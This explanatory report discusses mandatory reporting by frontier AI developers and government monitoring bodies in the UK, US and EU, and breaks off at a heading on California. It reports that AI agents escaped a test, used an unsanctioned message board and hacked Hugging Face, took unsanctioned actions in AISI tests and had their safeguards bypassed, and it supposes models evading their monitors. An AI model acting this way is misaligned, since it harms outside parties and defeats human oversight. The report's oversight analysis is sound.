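# Mandatory reporting by AI developers and central government monitoring of AI

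## What reporting duties and central monitoring are

Mandatory reporting by AI developers requires the companies that build the most advanced AI models to send a public authority specified information about those models. In central government monitoring, a public body tracks the capabilities and risks of AI across all developers and informs the rest of government. A country can have one without the other. The British government and the US federal government each run a body that tests models by agreement with the companies. The European Union has an office that can also demand information by law.

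Reporting duties and central monitoring both address a gap in knowledge between AI developers and governments. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the most advanced level, can test a model as soon as it exists. Officials usually learn about the model later, from the company's announcement or from a test the company has allowed, and the company largely decides how much they learn. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training and the make-up of the data, citing competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of government monitoring by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, discusses this case. The institute accepted that a company may have good reasons to withhold such details, such as keeping rivals from copying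 a model, but objected that the choice was left entirely to companies, which made it harder for government to work out a response.

### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program repeatedly adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. The first phase, pre-training, can use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure its scale by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A company has to secure the chips and plan the run well ahead, so it knows a large model is coming before there is one to test. A company reporting at this point can describe the planned scale and the security arrangements, but can only guess what the model will be able to do.

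After pre-training comes post-training, in which the company refines the model on narrower material so that it follows instructions, uses software tools and refuses certain requests. A growing share of the improvement in AI comes from this phase, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific assessment. A description that a company files when pre-training ends may therefore understate the finished model's capabilities.

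The developer also runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous things such as finding ways into computer systems. The results depend on which version is tested, because a model with safeguards may refuse a task that it could perform. Under agreements that the US government signed with three companies in May 2026, developers may hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

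A company can use a model internally long before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. Staff may use the model to write code or run experiments, and some of this work may help build the next model, which is called the automation of AI research. A reporting rule that starts at public release doesn't cover these earlier or unreleased uses.

The two main ways to release a model are to offer it as a service while keeping the weights, and to publish the weights for anyone to download. A company cannot recall weights once it has published them. With a service, the developer continues to update the model and watch for misuse. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of one does less damage. To judge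 those safeguards as a whole, an official would need information from several points in the model's life.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to send specified information to a public authority without being asked each time. A legislature that creates one must decide who reports, what they report, to whom, when, and what happens if they don't. Laws define who must report by computing power, spending or revenue. For example, the European Commission explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers to notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), puts the maximum fine for providers at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

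Reporting duties can vary most in their timing. Periodic reports are due on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter. Milestone reports are due at a set stage, such as before training or release. Material-change reports are due within days of an important development between periodic reports. Incident reports are due after a defined harmful or dangerous event.

Several other legal instruments also bring information to government, and people easily confuse them with reporting duties. Five documents show where the boundary runs.

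| Document | Who receives it | What prompts it | Does it fall under a reporting duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system card | Everyone | The release of a model | No |
| Incident notice | An authority | A harmful or dangerous event | Yes, if a law requires it |
| Answer to a regulator's question | An authority | The question | No |
| Confidential quarterly filing | An authority | The calendar | Yes, if a law requires it |
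| Licence application | An authority | A wish to do something that needs permission | No |

A system card is the public document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A law can require developers to publish one, but rivals and attackers can read it as well as officials, so developers have to leave some information out. The Ada Lovelace Institute gave the weights and architecture of powerful models as examples of information that government might need but that should not circulate widely.

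The incident notice meets the definition, but the duty is narrow because a company has to report only when an incident occurs. Europe's data protection law works this way, giving companies 72 hours to report a breach. Fear of penalties or reputational damage can also lead companies to under-report, a weakness the institute noted in incident schemes generally.

An answer to a regulator's question is much closer to a report, since it can be both confidential and compulsory. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, an article in The Next Web, notes that in the EU refusing to answer is itself punishable by a fine. Unlike a report, however, an answer comes only after the authority asks. The authority must already suspect that there is something worth asking about, and it will not ask for the test results of a model it has never heard of.

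A periodic report is one that the law requires a company to file at regular intervals. For example, a company might have to tell a government body every three months which models it is training, how they performed on their latest tests and how it uses them internally. Sending the same information without a legal requirement is voluntary disclosure, which the company can shorten or stop whenever it likes.

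A company that has filed a milestone report may go ahead whether or not anyone has read it, while a company that has applied for a licence must wait until the authority approves. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) mentioned reports that the Trump administration was considering "pre-clearance of new models", which would be a licence in this sense. A law that requires a report thirty days before release and lets the authority object within that time comes close to requiring a licence.

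The table omits audits because the company does not write them. In an audit, an outsider, sometimes a regulator with legal powers, examines the company's records and systems and reaches its own findings. Audits therefore have an authority that a company's account of itself lacks, but they cost much more per company. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought regulators were unlikely to be able to audit more than a fraction of AI systems and suggested that they focus on those that are high-risk or have poorly understood frontier capabilities.

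### What a central monitoring body does

Reports are of little use unless someone can understand them and compare them with other evidence. A central monitoring body does this through four tasks.

A central monitoring body tests AI models itself or studies tests run by others. It compares developers, which no single company can do fully, since each sees only its own unreleased models and chooses its own tests. It also uses the trend across successive models to estimate what the next ones will be able to do, and it advises ministers and departments that have almost no technical staff. The British government's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 is a public example of this work. The report draws together two years of government-led testing of leading models and identifies trends in cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people,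 according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

None of these tasks requires the power to give orders, and the three best-known bodies differ widely in what they may demand.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. It tests leading models before and after release, and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), it grew out of the April 2023 Foundation Model Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in early 2025.

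The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, which has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains that the change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The older abbreviation is still common, including on the centre's own pages. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's remit, which includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for national security risks, and comparisons of American systems with those of adversaries. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that the centre has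 $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and no permanent director. It also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems too sweeping, since NIST is taking public comments on one of the centre's draft guides until February 2027, but Congress did begin asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act through the office to request documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It is less clear whether the office has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended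 at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal that governments should watch AI systematically is older than any of these bodies, and at first it involved no reporting by companies. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments kept being surprised by technology that had been in research for a decade or more. The paper distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is measuring continually to notice change. Governments at the time mostly convened experts when a problem came up, and Whittlestone and Clark thought this was too slow.

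Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both the behaviour of AI systems already on the market and the progress of research. Their main example of the first was face recognition. In 2018 an independent project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and the following year the US standards institute NIST tested more than a hundred such systems and also found large disparities. They proposed replacing one-off tests like these with continuous testing. To follow research, officials could track the number of papers in each field, scores on standard tests, the size of datasets and the computing power behind each advance. Whittlestone and Clark already saw training compute as an early warning, because for language models it was directly related to the potential for benefit and harm.

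They wanted government to set the objectives for measurement and keep the core data and tools, with universities and contractors doing part of the work. Measuring in-house would give the public sector people who understood the technology. They thought the plan was most likely to fail if the measurement body had no connection to the officials who make decisions.

Whittlestone and Clark were cautious about access to companies, writing in a footnote that governments would examine what was commercially available and seek no more information than an ordinary customer could get. They allowed that security work might involve companies sharing confidential information about emerging threats. The rest of the plan relied on the openness of AI research, because an analyst could often work out a model's training compute from the published paper. Less than two years later, OpenAI withheld such details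 about GPT-4, which showed how easily a company could remove that evidence.

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and in the same month the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It left regulation to existing sector regulators and proposed seven functions for the centre:

- monitoring and evaluating the regulatory framework
- supporting its coherent application
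- assessing risks across sectors
- supporting innovators
- education and awareness
- horizon scanning
- keeping the framework compatible with those of other countries

The first item was mostly about whether the regulations worked, although it sounds like central monitoring. Risk assessment and horizon scanning covered the tasks of a monitoring body as this report uses the term.

The UK government raised a reporting duty only in a case study on large language models. It said that computing power is much easier to assess than data or talent, and that monitoring it "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". It added that the measure might lose value if development became more open-source, and it asked consultees whether measuring compute could help in governing such models. The case study also called specific regulation of these models premature. According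 to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the government was already setting up a central function to monitor risks when it responded to the consultation in 2024. Legislation moved more slowly, and *United Kingdom*, by the law firm Ashurst, describes changes to the law as still awaited.

Four months after the white paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a study of what existing observers of AI were missing. It reviewed seven of them, including Stanford University's annual AI Index, a public database of AI incidents and the catalogue of large models kept by the research group Epoch. The annual surveys quickly went out of date. The incident database depended on news stories and readers' submissions, so it over-represented conspicuous failures. Epoch had assembled figures on more than 500 models, but it had to estimate where developers published nothing, and it could not cover unreleased models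 at all. The institute concluded that developers did not systematically report basic facts such as the compute used in training or where the data came from. It also concluded that government was well placed to fill the gap, because government could act as a trusted intermediary for commercial secrets and, if necessary, compel disclosure.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations went well beyond the customer's view of 2021. Government could require standard disclosures from developers and could require cloud companies to support the process, for example by sharing information on how their machines are used. It should also ask companies for notice when they plan a large training run. For sensitive systems, the Institute proposed starting with voluntary sharing and, if companies held back, making it a legal obligation above some threshold of compute or dangerous capability. It wanted some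 information to go to specialist regulators, since a medicines regulator, for example, is better able to interpret facts about diagnostic software. But it thought that separate regulators would make overlapping and conflicting demands on the few developers whose models underlie other companies' products, so it suggested that one central body deal with those developers directly.

Three years later, in July 2026, the institute went further and called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found that AISI still relied on voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action.

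## Why a monitoring body might need compulsory reports

The case for giving a central monitoring body compulsory reports, on top of whatever testing it does, rests on five premises:

1. Governments must learn of new AI capabilities early enough to act.
2. Many of the decisive facts arise inside companies before a release, or without one.
3. Model tests, public benchmarks, chip sales and intelligence work do not reveal those facts.
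4. Companies will not disclose them reliably, or in comparable form, unless the law requires it.
5. A central body can see in many companies' reports what no single company can see.

All five are open to dispute. In Britain, where the monitoring body works entirely by consent, the fourth has become a live political question.

### Learning early enough to act

Governments had to improvise after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone blamed a "foresight gap": the British government could not see advances in AI coming, so it made policy in a hurry after each launch. Whittlestone had co-written the 2021 plan for measuring AI from the outside. The 2023 paper proposed that leading developers report to government before, during and after training their largest models, because those models were gaining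 abilities faster than officials could write policy for them.

Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that a government that responds late to AI may be unable to catch up, though it often can with other problems. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, but only a few are needed to run the finished model. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on many machines. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer has no reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments would do far better to stop such a model before it is trained than to contain it afterwards. To do that, they would have to know what companies were close to building.

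Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers do not know how widely chips can spread before governments lose track of them, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous development on its own. The paper therefore advises governments to act early, and its list of minimum measures includes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles.

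There is some tension in this argument, because if the thresholds are invisible, a company's report cannot show that one is near. Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk. Reports can still usefully show officials how fast capabilities are moving and in which direction, but the argument does not justify a government relying on them for timely warning.

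A more practical objection is that early knowledge is useless to a government with no power to act on it. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their public launch. The peer said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the exchange, in which the minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models in advance. The government had already been asked in January how it could delay a model that AISI judged would seriously help people build weapons. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister and now the minister for AI, replied that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use and pointed to sector-specific laws, according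 to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A government can do more with a warning than stop a release. Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments and industry use the time between a breakthrough and its spread to strengthen the systems that the new capability could be used to attack. They could repair weaknesses in widely used software, for example, or tighten the screening of orders for genetic material. A few months' warning helps with that work even if the release goes ahead on schedule. Preventing the release requires a legal power separate from compulsory reporting.

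### Facts that arise inside companies

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The press reported the incident widely. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The agents' behaviour in a company's own test had become a matter of public safety, and Onwurah did not know whether anyone had to tell the government about it.

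In 122 AISI test runs between 25 and 28 July, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some of these actions reached real systems, though AISI identified no resulting harm. Officials could study the events in detail because they had run the tests. When something similar happens inside a company, they depend on the company to tell them or on a victim to notice.

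Such cases may become more common. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. One reason to expect this is the automation of AI research. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, even if it could do no great damage itself. A company would have good reason to keep such a model for its own researchers. There is a separate dispute about how to measure this kind of use and whether a law should prescribe the measures.

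Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out that as developers do more safety work before release, the lag between a capability's appearance and its announcement may grow. A company that responsibly spends an extra three months on safeguards also leaves outsiders uninformed for three months longer.

One objection to compulsory reports is that a model used only by a company's staff reaches few people. Another is that most of what happens in development is routine. Runs fail, scores change from week to week, and a half-trained model has no settled abilities, so an official who received everything would learn little. Mulani and Whittlestone addressed this second objection by limiting their scheme to a small number of models that used exceptional computing power or had especially general capabilities, with reports that grew more complete as development went on. On the first objection, having few users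 is weak protection when the model itself can reach the internet, as the case of Hugging Face, which is outside OpenAI, shows.

### What other sources of information leave out

Mulani and Whittlestone wrote just after three leading developers had promised the British government early access to their models. They welcomed this but gave three reasons why access could not replace reports. A company's report is likely to include results from tests that the government lacks the capacity or expertise to run. It also contains some facts that nobody can learn by using the model, and it can arrive before the model is fully trained.

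The point about capacity is weaker than it was. Mulani and Whittlestone imagined a government team of one policy manager and two experts, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is now many times that size. State testers can also draw on national security knowledge, which AISI gives as a reason for having them.

The rest of the case for compulsory reports depends less on how skilled the government's testers are. Officials could test a finished model for as long as they liked without learning how much computing power its training took, which dangers the company chose not to test for, or how many of the company's engineers delegate their work to it. They also cannot test a model that the company has not yet given them.

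Public benchmarks, standard tests whose scores anyone can compare, have the same limitation and mostly cover models that have already been released. Records of chip sales come closer to an early warning. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so a government can work out who could train a very large model, but it cannot tell from sales records what buyers are doing with their chips. According to Barnett, devices that could distinguish training from ordinary use are still only prototypes and demonstrations.

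Better methods also let the same chips produce more capable AI each year. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually, which compounds to between 9 and 3,600 over two years. An analyst who knew the exact size of a data centre would therefore still face a 400-fold range of uncertainty about how much two years of better methods had increased its effective computing power. The developer, which has measured its own methods, can narrow that range considerably.

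Intelligence agencies can discover some of this information, and they may be the only source on foreign developers that refuse to cooperate. But spying on a domestic company is expensive and raises legal difficulties, and a statute could require the company to report the same information.

Microsoft puts testing, rather than reports, at the centre of oversight. It calls reliable testing the foundation for understanding AI and for decisions about its release, and says "it is time to make that testing mandatory" for government tests at the frontier. Its paper gives three reasons for public scrutiny of the most advanced models: their capabilities may be new, their risks are less well understood, and governments hold expertise and sensitive data that companies do not. In May the company was still working through voluntary arrangements with CAISI and AISI, which it announced in *Advancing AI evaluation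 with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

Testing's great advantage over reporting is that officials observe the model themselves. A company can describe its results selectively or misunderstand them. If a government had to judge whether one finished model was safe to release next week, and could have either the model or the company's report on it, it should choose the model.

However, a compulsory test depends on the capacity of the office that carries it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an American framework that requires a CAISI evaluation before release, and concluded that the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. CAISI cannot block a model under the framework, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. Reports would help because testers who know months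 ahead that a model is coming, and where its developer found it strongest, can prepare the right tests.

Microsoft's own proposals also require information that a release test cannot provide. The company wants governments to set graduated boundaries for autonomous AI research, allowing research that humans direct with the help of AI and applying stricter limits as AI systems take over more of the work. That research takes place inside companies, before there is a new model to submit. To know which limits applied, an authority would have to keep track of how much of this work each company had automated. Microsoft provides for some of this, since the powers it wants governments to have begin with requests for additional information, and it supports mandatory reports of defined critical incidents. Regular reports would be most useful before any such request or incident.

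### Voluntary cooperation and its limits

AISI has worked entirely by agreement, and it is the best evidence that governments can manage without compulsion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge it highly effective over its first three years. It has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, safety organisations around the world use its tools, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

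Such access can disappear quickly, as it did in the autumn of 2026. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had lost its early access and been offered it back within three weeks, through decisions that Britain did not control.

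A British statute might not have prevented this. It would have left two American companies facing contradictory demands from two governments, and they might well have obeyed the one at home. Compulsion works best where the developer is based, or where it badly wants to sell. But a statute would have made it illegal for the companies to refuse to share their models with AISI, which in September they could do without breaking any British rule.

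The public also finds it hard to judge how complete voluntary access is. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. Narayan said in the written answer, also published by Parallel Parliament, that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested. Cooperation may depend partly on this discretion, but Parliament cannot rely on a voluntary system if it cannot find out which developers are taking part.

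AISI itself has not asked for more. Its October paper says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort on good practice, which might later inform formal standards. The paper also says that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. AISI evidently sees a serious problem and prefers to work on it with the companies. That is sensible for a research body that depends on their trust, but it does little to settle what the law should be, because Parliament decides what companies must do.

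A committee of that Parliament took a different view five weeks later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work as invaluable and wants the government to protect and strengthen voluntary cooperation. It then sets out three things that such cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework, and at least six of them concern information:

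- the lack of statutory powers for access to models
- the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims
- insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release
- the absence of safety evidence before release
- the absence of mandatory incident reporting
- insufficient protection for whistleblowers

The other four headings cover the absence of definitions of acceptable harm, the lack of a power to halt deployment, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, and inadequate liability. None of the ten headings covers regular reports on models in development. But it would be hard to control internal use or verify safety claims without something like them. The committee's case for compulsory incident reports also applies to other facts. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. A government cannot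 decide this if it sees only the facts that companies choose to share.

Narayan, a minister, defended the voluntary system in the summer but declined to rule out a law on testing, eWeek reported. Companies are also still making pledges. In early December several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed ten statements of intent called the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the principles as an agreement on responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III.

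Competition is one reason to doubt that pledges will produce the information a monitoring body needs, even if companies act in good faith. A company that reports a worrying result while its rivals stay quiet may attract regulators and lose customers, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sees a similar failure across the industry. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that the technology sector has built a system that nobody inside it controls or feels fully accountable for. A legal duty to report that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of reporting first.

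The other reason is that, without compulsory reports, officials cannot tell what silence means. If no company mentions that a model has learned to evade its monitors, it may be that no model has done so, or that companies are keeping it to themselves. If companies must answer the question even when the answer is no, officials can learn from an honest company's answer, and a dishonest company commits an offence by lying, whereas before it would merely have been withholding information.

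Compulsory reporting also has drawbacks. Mulani and Whittlestone, who first proposed these reports, recommended a voluntary scheme. They worried that mandatory sharing, or duplicate requests from several authorities, might reduce both the amount and the quality of what companies sent. An engineer who talks to AISI by choice can say that a result looks strange and that nobody understands it yet. Once that statement could become evidence in an enforcement case, a lawyer will want to read it first, and the company may report only that evaluation is continuing.

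They also feared that reporting could discourage companies from running the tests most likely to find dangers. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a test confirms this, the developer has to report the result and may face delay, publicity and legal liability. A badly drafted duty would give it a reason not to run the test, because it would then have nothing to report.

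Mulani and Whittlestone raised these as possibilities and cited no case of either, but both follow from ordinary incentives, and a legislature should expect them. They proposed assuring companies about how the government could use the information, perhaps with some protection from liability. A law can go further by requiring each report to state which dangers the company tested for and which it did not. The monitoring body can then ask about a missing test or run it itself.

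The loss of frankness is harder to fix. Microsoft's paper suggests a partial answer in its treatment of incidents, which separates mandatory reports of defined critical events from protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signals. Under such an arrangement, the law would require a basic set of facts in a standard form and engineers would continue to talk alongside it, though some of those conversations would probably become more guarded. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what a government most needs. It would learn more about one puzzling model from candid voluntary talks, but a complete and comparable record would better show whether anything is happening that nobody has mentioned.

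### Seeing across companies

A developer whose latest model suddenly improves at breaking into computer networks cannot tell whether the improvement is specific to that model or whether every large model now gains this ability at about the same point. If it is specific to that model, a government needs to talk to only one company, but a general change means that models with weaker safeguards will soon have the same skill, and that banks and hospitals should start preparing.

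AISI's July tests are a small example of what can be learned by comparing companies. Agents from two rival companies took unauthorised actions in the same set of tests. If only one company's agents had done so, the natural explanation would have been a fault in that company's training. Because both did, AISI had reason to look at conditions the two shared, and the tests showed the risks that come with internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards.

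The numbers in company reports may not be comparable. If one developer's model solves 70 percent of its in-house hacking problems and another's solves 40 percent, the second developer may simply have set harder problems. Putting the two figures in one chart would produce an official but false ranking. Common tests would solve this, and a law can prescribe some, but they go out of date quickly. A monitoring body can instead compare how each company's scores change over time. If three companies each report that their score on their own unchanged test doubled within a quarter, that is strong evidence of a general shift, even though it doesn't show which model is best. This method requires companies to keep some tests fixed and to report when they alter them, which they have little reason to do for their own purposes.

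The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the American debate. Even so few companies may not share results voluntarily, because rivals will hesitate to show one another the results of unreleased models. If they did, they would have no obligation to give the combined results to a government. Five companies are too few for elaborate statistics, but a few analysts at a central body could read all their reports closely.

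Governments may eventually need to compare AI development across countries. Barnett suggests that the United States and China could exchange information about the location of major data centres and the capabilities of unreleased models, partly to build trust and partly so that each could judge how close the other was to something dangerous. A government can share this information only if its own companies have reported it.

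### One model from January to July

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of instrument affects what officials know. A company starts training a large model in September and finishes in mid-January. In February it gives the model to its own researchers, who use it to write code and run experiments. On 10 April, after further post-training, the model becomes far better at finding weaknesses in software. The company gives it to government testers on 15 June and releases it on 15 July.

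The table compares three arrangements, each used alone, on the assumption that all reports are honest. In the first, the government tests models in the month before release. In the second, companies file a report on the last day of every quarter, covering models in training and in internal use. In the third, companies file milestone reports before training starts, when it ends, and thirty days before release.

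| Month | Release testing alone | Quarterly reports | Milestone reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nothing | A large run is under way, from the December report | Training has ended; first test results |
| February | Nothing | No change | No change |
| March | Nothing | On the 31st: the model exists, its first test results, and researchers are using it | No change |
| April | Nothing | No word of the new hacking skill | No word of the new skill or of internal use |
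| May | Nothing | No change | No change |
| June | From the 15th: whatever the testers find | On the 30th: the new skill | On the 15th: the new skill and the planned safeguards |
| July | Test results; the model is public | The model is public | The model is public |

With release testing alone, officials learn that the model exists five months after the company finished it. The quarterly report cuts that delay to 75 days, and the milestone report nearly eliminates it. Testers also can't learn from experiments on the finished model how the company has used it internally. By the time they receive it, the company may have been using it for four months to help build its successor.

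Reports work less well for the hacking skill. The developer reports it 81 days after it appeared under the quarterly schedule, and after 66 days under the milestone schedule. Testers who received the model on 15 June might find the skill within a week, before the quarterly report arrived. Neither schedule works well for a sudden change between filing dates. A material-change report, due within days of the improvement in April, would have given software companies roughly three months to fix the weaknesses before the public could use the model to look for them.

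The arrangements work better together. The testers learn from the January milestone to expect a model, the March report describes how the company is using it, and the June tests show whether the descriptions were accurate. If the company in the invented case had instead cancelled the release in May and kept the model for internal use, release testing alone would have produced no information.

### What monitoring gives back to reporting

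Compulsory reports give a monitoring body information, and the body in turn helps officials interpret the reports, which is difficult to do with one report alone. If a company says that its model completed six of ten steps in a simulated attack, an official who has never seen another such report cannot tell whether six is alarming or ordinary. A body with two years of tests, as AISI had when it published its trends report, can compare the figure with those of earlier models and say how quickly the number is rising.

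Monitoring also gives companies a reason to report accurately. Suppose a company reports six steps and government testers get nine with the same model. The company may have used a weaker method, or tested a version whose safeguards made it refuse. Either way, officials can raise a specific discrepancy with the company. They do not have to repeat every test. If a developer knows the government will check some of its results, but not which ones, it has good reason to take care over all of them.

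Finally, a body that works with models will know what to ask. Mulani and Whittlestone's 2023 outline included the safeguards in place during a company's evaluations, but in general terms, since nobody then had much experience of agents escaping from a test. After July 2026, such a body can ask specifically whether the agents under test can reach the internet, which tools they have, whose credentials they hold, and which of the usual safeguards the company has switched off.

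## Reporting duties in law and in bills

California has the only American law in force that requires frontier developers to report on a regular schedule to a public authority, the state's emergency services. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The federal government also required reports from developers for about a year, until President Trump revoked the order that imposed the requirement. It now relies on agreements with companies and on a demand, which no statute backs, that they disclose incidents. The European Union requires more of developers than any American law and can impose far larger fines, but its rules apply mainly to models that reach the market.

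### The first federal duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

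A president needs a statute's permission to make a private company hand over information. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the government to demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already used this power to survey defence suppliers.

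The Bureau of Industry and Security sent leading developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, shortly before the order's 90-day deadline. That September it proposed a rule to make the survey permanent. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the January survey a pilot and presents the rule as an extension of the bureau's long practice of surveying the defence industry.

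Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter in which it carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. Notices would have been due on the 15th of April, July, October and January. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. A company that had reported once but had nothing more to declare would have had to confirm this for the next seven quarters. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

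In the previous section's hypothetical case, training began in September. A company that had settled its plans by June would have had to notify the bureau by 15 July. If the bureau had sent its questions promptly, it would have had the answers before training started. No law now in force in the United States would give officials that much notice.

The legal basis was open to challenge, though no court ever had to decide the question. A standing quarterly duty on companies whose main products are commercial chatbots is a broader use of a defence statute than a survey of aircraft-parts makers, which few people would dispute. The bureau argued that the models behind the chatbots could also assist in cyberattacks or help non-experts develop weapons, so their capabilities mattered to defence whoever the customers were.

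The department had not issued a final rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He rescinded Biden's order that day through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The rule never became final, so the quarterly duty never bound any company. The only compulsory reports that companies filed were their answers to the survey.

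Trump's revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. A later president could order a new survey under the same section without asking Congress, and could probably send out the questions within three months, as Biden did. The next president could cancel it just as quickly, which is a serious weakness because monitoring depends on comparing reports over several years.

### California

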